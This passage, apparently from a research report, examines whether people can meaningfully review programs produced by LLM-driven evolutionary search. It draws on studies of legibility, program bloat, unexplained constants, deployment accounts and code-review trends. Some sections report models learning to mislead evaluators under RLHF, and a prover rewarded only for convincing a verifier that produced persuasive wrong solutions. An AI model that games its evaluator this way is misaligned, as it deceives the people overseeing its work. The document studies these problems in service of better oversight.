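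The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the lost readability. If so, limiting the length of evolved programs to keep them readable could instead make them harder to read.

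The critics did not rerun the programming experiment. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws accounted for most of the effect on programming. In a reply on the same page, the original researchers argue that cutting off long inputs is common in such training and that many companies can't afford to avoid it.

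After this exchange, the programming result is still the best available evidence that training on a stand-in for approval can make faulty code harder to judge, but it doesn't reliably show how much harder. Chandna and colleagues think that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the study shows how large the problem is in ordinary RLHF.

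### Training for solutions that people can check

Selection can also make solutions easier to check with the right reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using written solutions to grade-school math problems.

In one study, researchers trained a model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways at once, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. Evolved programs could become obscure for the same reason, even if no reviewer's verdict ever influences the search, because a search that scores only performance does not reward clarity.

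The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, no matter how convincing. In each round, the researchers used known answers to train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also had the larger model write convincing incorrect solutions, which gave the next verifier harder training examples.

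Over several rounds, the model's accuracy improved, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. The main human test collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors. The researchers were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. If this held for programs, a small model could help score readability without a person reading every candidate.

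The method worked well when the verifier was about a thousandth as large as the main model, measured by the computation used to train each. A verifier a tenth of that size made the training unstable, and one as large as the main model led to solutions that were hard to read.

The model trained to produce checkable solutions reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

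They also tried rewarding the model only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. This setup is the closest to feeding a reviewer's approval back into a search. In the early rounds, the model learned to write convincing solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time. Later verifiers generally resisted this for longer, but a small pilot study with some design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. Approval was a useful reward only when combined with an independent measure of correctness.

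Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, offer a way to avoid the loss in accuracy. They leave the problem-solving model unchanged and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Its translations were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the original solutions and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because their version gave the model no room to reason before writing its solution. They used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although they observed that the translations became shorter and better organized.

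A company could apply this idea to an evolved program by letting the search optimize performance alone and then asking a language model to rewrite the winner for a human reviewer. The evaluator could run both versions and compare their outputs. The company should then install the rewritten version, because the reviewer read that version and two programs that agree on every test may still differ elsewhere. If the program must run very fast, the rewrite may lose some of the performance that the search gained.

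Both of these methods depend on known answers. Math problems have answer keys, but no one has a list of which schedulers will drain a town's reservoir. Companies could collect programs whose side effects were discovered after installation and use them to train a verifier or give reviewers practice, but this would mostly help with similar harms. A translator also works from the program it receives, so even a very clear version of the truck-loading rule would still contain nothing about how hot the yard gets.

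## How long and obscure evolved programs become

Evolved programs often grow longer during a search and accumulate unexplained numbers. Both tendencies weaken the case for human review, because reviewers must be able to read and understand the winning program.

### Growth during a search

Pelleriti and colleagues measured how programs grew in EvoTrace, their collection of 121 recorded search runs of 100 iterations each. It contains 10,672 programs from four search systems and five language models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten C++ problems from programming contests that award more points for better solutions.

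On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the seed. On the contest problems, both counts stayed close to their starting values, but those seeds were already large. The published figures are ratios, so they don't show how many lines a reviewer would have to read. At the median ratios for the mathematical tasks, a hypothetical seed with 60 lines and 20 constants would grow to about 80 lines and 34 constants.

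This growth is modest, perhaps partly because few edits separate the winner from the seed. The median was six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, and most of each run produced programs that contributed nothing to the winner. A reviewer could therefore read the edits in order, with the change in score after each, instead of starting with the finished program.

That works less well if one edit replaces nearly everything. In one run, the model replaced three lines with 127 that relied on two numerical libraries. Library calls also make line counts misleading, because much of what the program does is in code the reviewer doesn't see.

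### Numbers without reasons

Constants are probably a bigger obstacle to human review than extra lines. Changing a constant was the most common kind of edit in EvoTrace, and it can alter a program's behavior without making the program longer.

One search was for the best way to place points in a triangle. Its programs used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as a "temperature" falls. One program set the cooling rate to 0.99992, and the next version changed it to 0.99988. A few iterations later the programs went back to 0.99992, then dropped it and restored it again. Such reversals were typical. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

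If the program multiplies the temperature by the cooling rate at every step, the temperature halves about every 8,700 steps with the first rate and every 5,800 with the second, even though the two rates look almost the same. A careful reader can calculate this but still can't tell which rate is better or why the winning program uses the one it does. A comment may not help either, since the one the model wrote beside one such number, "slightly slower cooling", compares it with an earlier version that the reader doesn't have.

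Some constants in evolved programs have no rationale for a reviewer to find. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a language model combined two parent programs. One parent used groups of at least 7 data points, the other used groups of at least 10, and the new program used 8. The model also set several other constants between the parents' values.

Reviewers can check a constant when they know what it should be. Anyone who knows what "hexadecimal" means could see that the number converter in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues used the wrong base. An evolved constant usually has no definition to check it against. Suppose the data center scheduler stops sending jobs to a hall once it is 83% full. The reviewer can't tell whether that limit protects the cooling plant or just happened to shorten the average wait on last month's jobs. An unexplained number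 is still useful if it at least prompts her to ask the engineers how full the hall can safely be.

Constants may also work well only on the evaluator's test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues took the contest programs that had improved on the public tests and ran them on the contests' private tests. In 9 of 30 comparisons, the final program did better than the seed on the public tests but worse on the private ones. They don't trace these losses to constants, although changing constants was the most common edit on these tasks too. A reviewer could not have predicted the losses from the programs' length.

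The way a model submits its changes seems to affect how much it adjusts constants. On one contest problem, a model that sent small edits often restored a line it had deleted, but with new numbers. Such lines made up 20% of the code it changed, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends keeping protected code fixed, which is easier with small edits. Companies may therefore have to choose between fewer arbitrary constants and a smaller set of changes to check.

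### Growth without function

Long before language models could write code, researchers evolved programs using genetic programming, which randomly changes programs and swaps random pieces between them. They soon noticed that the programs kept growing without getting better, and called this bloat.

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) ran such searches for up to 100,000 generations to see how large the programs would grow. In the main experiments, each program took six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to use two of them to select which of the other four to output. The programs could use only the operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR.

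After 400 generations, one program that solved the problem perfectly had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 had any effect on its output. At one instruction per second, a person would need more than four hours to read the whole program but less than two minutes to read those 111 instructions.

A short expression shows how thousands of instructions can be useless:

```text
(D0 AND (D0 NAND D0)) AND (anything at all)
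```

`D0 NAND D0` is always the opposite of `D0`, so the first pair of brackets always gives 0, and so does the whole expression, whatever the second pair contains. In Langdon's programs, a small core of working instructions was surrounded by constants of this kind, with huge amounts of idle code beneath them.

The usual explanation for bloat is that idle code protects the working code. If a random change can land anywhere in a program, it is less likely to damage the working code when the program is longer. Longer programs therefore have more descendants that still work, even though they perform no better themselves.

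Langdon's data fit this explanation. Even after every program solved the problem, some swaps produced broken offspring, and these tended to be small. About 90% of them inherited their basic structure from a smaller-than-average parent. Selection removed the broken offspring, which raised the average size. Langdon suggests that this cause of growth disappears once programs are so large that fewer than one swap per generation damages a core. He estimates that this happens when program size roughly equals the number of programs times the size of the core, or about 250,000 instructions in his main experiments. Later runs with a smaller population partly supported this limit, but individual programs grew far beyond it.

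In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) tested the explanation more directly by simulating creatures that compete for food. Each creature follows its own short program. Under one set of conditions, every creature died after carrying out two instructions, "reproduce" and "move", so any later instructions never ran. The two-instruction program dominated for 20,000 generations. Longer programs then displaced it, although creatures with those programs carried out the same two instructions.

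In that version of the simulation, each newborn's program had a fixed chance of one random mutation, however long the program was. In a long program, the mutation usually hit an instruction that would never run. Stevenson then gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, so extra length no longer protected the first two instructions, and the longer programs lost their advantage. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the simulated world is very artificial and the paper illustrates the result with one representative run.

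A language model chooses where to edit by reading the program, not at random, and it usually edits the part it is trying to improve. Idle code should therefore offer much less protection against harmful changes. If programs written by language models also grow, the cause is probably different.

### The same growth with language models

Evolved programs do grow longer. Zhang and colleagues used language models to improve software for symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The software keeps 100 candidate formulas and repeatedly combines promising ones. The models wrote the selection operator, the Python code that decides which formulas to combine. To score an operator, the evaluator ran the software with it on four datasets and measured how well the resulting formulas fit held-out data. A score of 1 would be a perfect fit.

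The researchers controlled length by asking for at most 30 lines in the prompt and by penalizing an operator during the search if another of the same length or shorter scored at least as well. The penalty was larger when the two operators were similar. The table compares searches with and without these controls. Some prompts also included expert advice about what makes a good operator.

| Model and prompt | Lines, controlled | Lines, uncontrolled | Score, controlled | Score, uncontrolled |
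|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

These figures are medians of three runs, except the 222 lines, which comes from the only run of its kind that finished within 24 hours. Without controls, the best operators were roughly two to six times as long but scored no better. The extra lines may still have affected what the operators did.

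Expert advice also seems to have kept uncontrolled programs shorter, perhaps because a model told what a good operator needs tries fewer additions. The advice raised scores too, so companies have good reason to provide it even if they don't care about length.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to language models' tendency to write overly long and intricate code when they try to improve a program. EvoTrace suggests one way this could happen, which is that a common kind of edit adds a component and keeps everything already there. Such edits were more prominent on the mathematical tasks, where programs grew, than on the contest problems, where programs didn't grow. A model that combines two programs may similarly keep features of both, and if the score ignores length, the model isn't rewarded for removing any.

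### Length and reviewers' accuracy

Whether this growth matters depends on how much worse reviewers become as programs get longer, which the experiments with planted faults are poorly suited to measure. Braz and colleagues used two versions of the same vacation code, with 137 and 145 lines, each with two classes and six methods. Length did not explain the gap in detection rates between them. The programs in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues varied much more, from 75 to 528 lines, but they also performed different tasks and contained different faults.

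The uncontrolled operators in the table fall well within that range of lengths, but the experiments don't show how much a company would gain by cutting a program from 124 lines to 50.

Human review would probably benefit somewhat from the shorter program, because a reviewer with an hour would have more than twice as much time for each line. Reviewers also do better on the files they see first, which suggests that their attention declines as they read, so the functions near the end of one long file may get the least careful reading.

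The growth that Pelleriti and colleagues measured on mathematical tasks is small by comparison. A reviewer who can handle 100 lines can probably handle 133. But judging a cooling rate may be no easier in a ten-line program than in a long one.

### A fault that survived in fifty lines

In the searches that Zhang and colleagues ran, controlling length did not measurably lower scores, although scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so a small loss could have escaped notice. The uncontrolled searches also used a different rule for deciding which programs survived, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of controlling length. A separate test with more frequent mutations gave a similar result, with 48 lines instead of 101 and the same score of 0.82.

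The prompt alone didn't keep programs within the limit, as every median in the table is above 30 lines. The researchers added the penalty because they knew models don't always obey a length limit. A company that needs a firm limit can automatically discard longer programs, as *Let the Barbarians In* also advises, but this could remove a useful program that a later edit would have shortened. A limit can also encourage dense code, as may have happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

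The winning operator, which Zhang and colleagues call Omni, shows how much a reader may still have to work out in about 50 lines. One line sorts the candidate formulas:

```python
population[np.lexsort((complexity, subset_mse[:, i]))[0]]
```

The line picks the formula with the smallest error and uses complexity only to break ties, although it appears to sort by complexity first. This is because `np.lexsort` gives priority to the last item in its list.

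This line works as intended, but the researchers found a fault in the operator by analyzing the code closely. Omni divides the data into small groups and picks the best formula for each. With the researchers' settings, half of the 50 groups are consecutive blocks of at least seven rows. A small dataset runs out of rows before the last blocks, leaving them empty. For an empty block, the code sets every formula's error to infinity, so all the formulas tie and Omni picks the simplest one, however badly it fits the data.

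Judging from the code, the operator leaves some of its 25 blocks empty whenever there are 168 rows or fewer. With 80 rows, 13 blocks are empty. The smallest dataset in the search had 240 rows, of which 192 were used for fitting, so the problem never arose during evaluation. When the researchers repaired the operator, it did better on small datasets.

As with the cache rules in *Vulcan*, careful reading found something here that the score did not reflect. This case also shows why a short program can still be hard to review. The line that handles empty blocks looks like a sensible precaution, so it could easily reassure a reader. To find the fault, the reader has to multiply the number of blocks by the unexplained constant 7 and know that people may use the operator on small datasets.

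### Removing code that does nothing

Another way to shorten a program is to delete parts of the winning program and keep each deletion that leaves the score unchanged. On Langdon's logic problem, this could have reduced 15,495 instructions to little more than the 111 that mattered. It would have been safe because the evaluator tested all 64 combinations of the six inputs, so a part that made no difference in those tests could never make one.

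Sometimes a deletion even improves a program. In one EvoTrace run, the model removed the final phase of an optimization and changed some constants in the same edit, and the score rose. But deletions made during a search may not last, because models often put back lines they have removed. It makes more sense to clean up the winning program after the search ends.

Running the evaluator takes most of the time. To test removing each line of a 100-line program, one at a time, a company would need 100 evaluations. If each took ten minutes, the upper end of what Google Cloud recommends, they would take about 17 hours on one machine, or much less on several. Finding pairs of lines that can be removed together but not individually would require further tests.

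The more serious problem is that most evaluators cover only a small part of what a program will encounter. Code that had no effect there may be essential elsewhere, and the repair to Omni is a good example. The researchers added a line that discards empty blocks:

```python
structured = [s for s in structured if s.size > 0]
```

No block is empty in the four datasets used in the search, so this line has no effect on them. An automatic cleanup that used those datasets would delete the line and bring back the fault. If the replayed month had no power failure, a cleanup could also delete a line in the data center scheduler that stops sending jobs to a row without power.

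A safer procedure would be to use the score only to find lines that seem to do nothing, then ask a reviewer what each one is for. The reviewer would have a short list of questions to answer, and some of the answers would reveal conditions the evaluator should have included.

### Rewriting the winner

A company could also have a language model rewrite the entire winning program, the way Kim and Lee's translator does, but the new version would carry the same risk as a shortened program.

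Pelleriti and colleagues used a more limited kind of rewriting to measure how much of a search's progress came from changing constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of search runs and asked a language model to pick the constants worth adjusting and give a sensible range and a one-sentence reason for each. Their software then moved these constants, a median of six per program, into a named list at the top of the program. A standard optimization method tried 24 combinations of values and left the rest of the program unchanged.

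The method, which adjusts a program's constants, improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. Of the 15 programs that could be compared with the final winner of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while an earlier program from that search reached 0.886 after the method adjusted its constants.

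A company might therefore benefit from stopping a mathematical search earlier, choosing a program that people understand, and adjusting its constants separately. This would take about 24 evaluations for each program it tried. The result may not be shorter than the final winner, since the researchers studied scores, not length. But its most important constants would be named and in one place, and a reviewer could read the rest as an ordinary algorithm.

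She would still not know why the cooling rate was 0.99992. But with the constants in a list, an engineer could easily run the program with other values and measure what changed, including effects the original score left out. For example, the engineer could replace the scheduler's limit of 83% with 75% and 90% in a simulator that also tracks the temperature of the hall.

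## Readable programs in use: reported harms and the review they receive

An evolved program that has been in use for a year has run under conditions that no evaluator included, so its owner can learn about side effects that a reviewer could only guess at. Owners have published little about what they learned. Nearly everything known about evolved programs in use comes from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, or from its customers.

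### What companies report

The Borg function, which saves Google an average of 0.7% of its computing resources, has the longest public record. Google first tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements from the running data centers confirmed the simulator's results.

This is good evidence that the function works as intended and that the gain did not come from exploiting the evaluator. It provides little evidence about side effects, because the only published figure measures the quantity the search was optimizing. Google has not said whether large jobs now wait longer or whether fewer machines are completely idle, although it could probably find out.

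Novikov and colleagues say the function's human-readable code made it easy to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They don't describe the review, including who read the function, how long they took, or whether they knew about power and cooling as well as scheduling. Other safeguards probably applied too. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a different scheduling tool, based on a learned model that people couldn't read the way they read code. Engineers built that model directly into Borg's software, partly so that it would go through equally rigorous testing and rollout.

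In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a longer list of uses, which again reported only gains. One evolved rule for merging files in Google's Spanner database reduced the amount of data written for each request by 20%. In databases of this type, merging files less often reduces writes but usually leaves more files for each read to search. The list omits how the rule reduces writes and whether reads became slower. An engineer who knows such databases would ask about reads immediately, so a reviewer could plausibly catch this kind of side effect.

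The same list includes a circuit for Google's AI chips that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient". A reviewer's experience helps less with a counterintuitive design, but chip designers can use formal checks. For an earlier evolved circuit, Google required verification that the new version still worked correctly. Such checks need an exact definition of correct behavior, which routing rules and schedulers rarely have.

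*How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) shows more clearly what a score included. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan tours for a warehouse in Poland, where up to several dozen workers drive electric trucks among more than 17,700 picking locations. The evaluator measured the average distance per pick on 60 tours from about an hour of work. It penalized plans that overloaded a truck, left out an order, assigned a box twice, served newer orders before older ones or took too long to compute.

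The winning program is now in production. It improved routing efficiency by 10.4%, which would save more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year at full scale. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria describe it as a set of human-readable rules that warehouse teams can review and adjust.

One of these rules starts each tour in an area where many of the needed items are close together. A warehouse worker might ask whether several trucks will now crowd into the same aisles, since none of the listed penalties concerns traffic. Another rule returns orders to the pool if they don't fit a tour well. A supervisor might ask how often an awkward order can go back before someone picks it, although the penalty for serving newer orders first should limit the delay. Nobody has reported either problem, and FM Logistic's chief information officer says working conditions have improved. According to the account, warehouse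 teams can review the rules, but it includes no report that they have done so.

JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) gives the most detail about checks after a search. The company wanted to speed up the indexing that runs when someone opens a project in an IDE, the application in which programmers write code. Most searches of more than 50 iterations improved the score on an artificial benchmark by 15% to 20%. Engineers then tried five of the evolved programs in the full application, and only two were measurably faster. The best reduced indexing time from 17.4 to 16.6 seconds, about 4.6%.

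Yet Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, in their announcement for Google Cloud, write that JetBrains improved its IDE's performance by "over 15-20%", when that was the benchmark result. This mistake is a reason to be cautious about the other companies' figures, which are harder to check against a detailed account.

JetBrains' engineers review the programs themselves and decide whether to release them, but the company doesn't report what they found by reading. The test in the full application exposed the weaker programs. When JetBrains published its account in May 2026, it still planned to check whether users benefited, and it did not say that it had released any of the programs. Among the many other customers that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, only qBraid, a quantum computing company, mentions people reading the result.

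### The absence of reported harm

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported an external side effect or an interaction effect from an evolved program in use. This is mildly reassuring, because a disaster would probably have made the news, but it is weak evidence against smaller or slower harms.

Suppose companies had put 20 evolved programs into service and discovered and disclosed every serious harm. If 14% of such programs were harmful, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 20 was. If companies disclosed only one harm in four, there would be the same chance of no reports even if more than half of such programs were harmful. These figures are invented, and the real share of harmful programs is probably far lower, but the lack of reports can't establish that.

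Companies could fail to report harms without hiding anything. For example, a company that never measures its effect on a town's water has nothing to disclose, and the town doesn't know that the company's scheduler changed. Outside researchers can't easily find these harms either, since they usually don't know where evolved programs are running. Most published accounts are also partly promotional.

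### BBR and the other traffic on a link

Programs that people designed have a longer record, and outsiders have studied some of them. They are only a rough comparison for evolved programs, because their designers could explain the reasons for each rule. The programs studied are also well known because something went wrong, so they can show how a harm gets past readers but not how often one does.

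One analogue is internet congestion control, which limits how fast each computer sends data over a shared link so that the queue at the link doesn't overflow and lose data. Cubic, a widely used congestion control algorithm, speeds up until data is lost and then slows down. BBR, which Google published in 2016, instead estimates how much data the link can carry and how long a round trip takes, and sets its speed from those estimates. Anyone could read its description, and its code became part of Linux.

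BBR works well when a connection has a link to itself. *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) confirmed this in simulations but also found that BBR connections shared a link unfairly with one another and with Cubic.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness of Congestion-Based Congestion Control*, found one form of this unfairness after installing BBR on cloud servers in different parts of the world. Connections with long round trips took bandwidth from connections with short ones. The researchers traced this to how BBR tests for spare capacity, by sending about 25% faster than its bandwidth estimate for roughly one round trip.

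Suppose two connections each send 40 megabits a second, one with a round trip of 10 milliseconds and the other 100 milliseconds. During a test, the first sends an extra 0.1 megabits and the second an extra 1 megabit. The extra data waits in the same queue, so the second connection fills more of the queue and gets more of the link. It then measures a higher speed and raises its estimate.

A reader could have predicted this effect from the published rule by imagining a second connection with a different round-trip time. Ma and colleagues explained the effect this way after they had seen it, and they designed a fairer version. The result surprised them even though they specialized in networks and could have read the rule before installing BBR.

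BBR's effect on Cubic connections is harder to predict. *Fifty Shades of Congestion Control* (2019) reports measurements using Jain's index, which for two connections is 1 when they get equal speeds and 0.5 when one gets all the bandwidth. Two Cubic connections scored 0.93, while BBR and Cubic together scored 0.62. At constant speeds, 0.62 would mean that one connection got about 89% of the bandwidth and the other 11%.

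BBR doesn't always get more bandwidth than Cubic. In a test with one BBR connection and three Cubic ones, BBR averaged about 0.3 megabits a second, while each Cubic connection averaged between 24 and 30. BBR tends to do better than Cubic where routers have little room for queues, because Cubic slows down after losses that BBR mostly ignores. So which users suffer depends on equipment owned by many different companies. A reader could foresee that the two algorithms would conflict, but researchers needed measurements to find out who would lose.

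### Retries that keep a system down

Some rules that have contributed to long outages are even easier to read than BBR. A program that needs an answer from another computer may simply ask again if none arrives:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    reply = send(request, timeout=1)
    if reply is not None:
        return reply
```

This program makes up to three attempts and waits one second for each. Most reviewers would approve it, and they would usually be right, because it hides brief faults from users.

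Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A short fault creates a backlog, and answers start to take longer than a second. Every program that uses the service then makes all three attempts, so the service receives 2,100 requests a second. It falls further behind and spends much of its time answering programs that have stopped waiting. The retries keep the service overloaded after the fault is gone. It recovers only if original demand falls below about 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity, or if engineers intervene, for example by turning off the retries.

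Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, describe metastable failures, in which a feedback loop keeps a system down after the original trigger has gone. They studied a decade of experience with very large systems and found that these failures can happen without any software bug, hardware fault or configuration error. The root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable.

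In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and retry rules were by far the most common reason that systems stayed down.

But such failures are rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper from Amazon, points out that protective features such as caches and load balancing prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds. A reviewer who rejected every feature that could contribute to a feedback loop would make most systems less reliable.

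Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. An engineer who has experienced one caused by retries would recognize the danger in the code above and ask what limits the total number of attempts. But she couldn't tell from the code how close the service runs to its capacity, or whether the programs that call hers also retry. Three programs in a chain, each making up to three attempts at the next step, can turn one user's click into 27 requests to the last service, even though each program would look harmless to its own reviewer.

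A checklist of known loops would help, but it would be incomplete. Bronson and colleagues also mention caching, slow error handling and load balancing, and Brooker (2021) thinks there are many more.

Program search could make such loops more likely, because evaluators often reward efficiency and reliability. A scheduler that fits more jobs onto the same machines lets its operator run those machines closer to full capacity, which leaves less room for a burst of retries. A simulator that replays recorded jobs won't reveal this problem, because the recording doesn't include the retries that people and programs would make in response to new delays.

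### A health score that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one such score with patients' medical records at a large hospital. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

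Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so their costs understated how much care they needed. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

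The score came from a statistical model, not a few lines of code, so it resembles the Borg function less closely than a retry rule does. But the mistake was choosing cost as the model's target, and that choice can be explained in one sentence. A reader who checked only whether the model used race would have been reassured. Researchers had documented for decades that Black Americans often receive less care for the same illness, and a reviewer who knew this could have seen the problem as soon as she read what the model predicted.

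The comparison with medical records exposed the harm because it measured health directly, which the score's designers had not done. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, the disparity fell by 84%.

This case is the most encouraging for human review, and it suggests starting with the evaluator. Before reading FM Logistic's rules, for example, a reviewer could ask who might be worse off even if the average distance per pick fell. Asking this requires no knowledge of code, so a warehouse supervisor could ask it too.

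### How much attention reviewers now give

A company may have the knowledge a review needs and still not use it if its reviewers are in a hurry. No study has measured how carefully people review evolved programs, but several have examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote an average of 4.0 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.4 for changes that showed traces of AI tools and 1.8 for other changes.

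People still reviewed most changes. In early 2024, about 78% of accepted changes had at least one human reviewer besides the author. In June 2026 the figure was 79% for changes without traces of AI and 71% for changes with them.

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer, rather than from reviewers commenting less on each change. The published totals imply that the average reviewed change grew by at least 60%, from about 370 lines to about 600 without traces of AI and 770 with them. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the change had traces of AI.

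Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read closely and find nothing to say, or skip minor points that an AI reviewer has already raised. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people may not read. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the changes without traces probably include some that AI wrote.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed, and they reached the target ten months later. Review changed considerably over the study:

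| Share of changes with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with written comments by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but because there were so many more changes, people commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month and approved many more without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention, which they spread over much more code.

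The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It would be even less likely to reflect harm outside the company, because engineers usually reverse a change when it causes trouble for them or their users.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public code changes written by AI agents. In mid-2025, people accepted over half of these changes without any human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward the rate for changes written by people, which stayed at about 14%.

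However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who examined the code for 40% of the agents' changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was about 22%. Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

Program search also raises the question of who should read the winning program. The engineer who set up the search knows the problem best, but she also wrote the evaluator, and she could have measured the cooling water if she had thought of it. A colleague from another part of the company is more likely to notice what she left out.

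### Why one evolved program may be different

These studies are only a rough guide to how companies will review evolved programs. Most reviewers of pull requests handle many changes, few of which are worth a long investigation. A company that expects one routing program to save 15,000 kilometers a year can justify having several people study it for a week, and can choose people who know the warehouse instead of whichever programmer is free.

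Comment rates are particularly uninformative for short programs. Even at the early-2024 rate of four comments per thousand lines, a 50-line program would average one comment per five reviews. The rate also doesn't measure how serious a comment is, so it would greatly understate the value of a review that raised a single serious objection.

In other ways, an evolved program is harder to review than an ordinary change. Often nobody can explain why an evolved constant has its value, whereas a programmer can usually explain why she wrote a line. The program also comes with a measured benefit, which the company gives up if the reviewer rejects it. A reviewer who suspects that trucks will crowd into the same aisles may find it difficult to argue against a gain of 10.4% if she can't put a number on the harm.

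Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people understand the work they approve. An independent expert questions the people responsible, who have to answer without help from AI. If they can't explain the work, they have to stop working on it until they can. In one invented example, a team says that its software ignores test runs that ended early, but the code fills in the missing results with typical values from completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Every change to that software had passed review.

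Nobody has yet tried such audits. An audit of an evolved program's review could show whether the reviewer followed the program's text and could predict what the program would do. To learn whether the reviewer had considered side effects, the auditor would also have to ask about the environment where the program will run.

The advantage of having only one program to review may not last. According to Novikov and colleagues, Google already regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips. A company that installs an evolved program every day will probably review these programs the way it reviews its other code, and approve many without comment.
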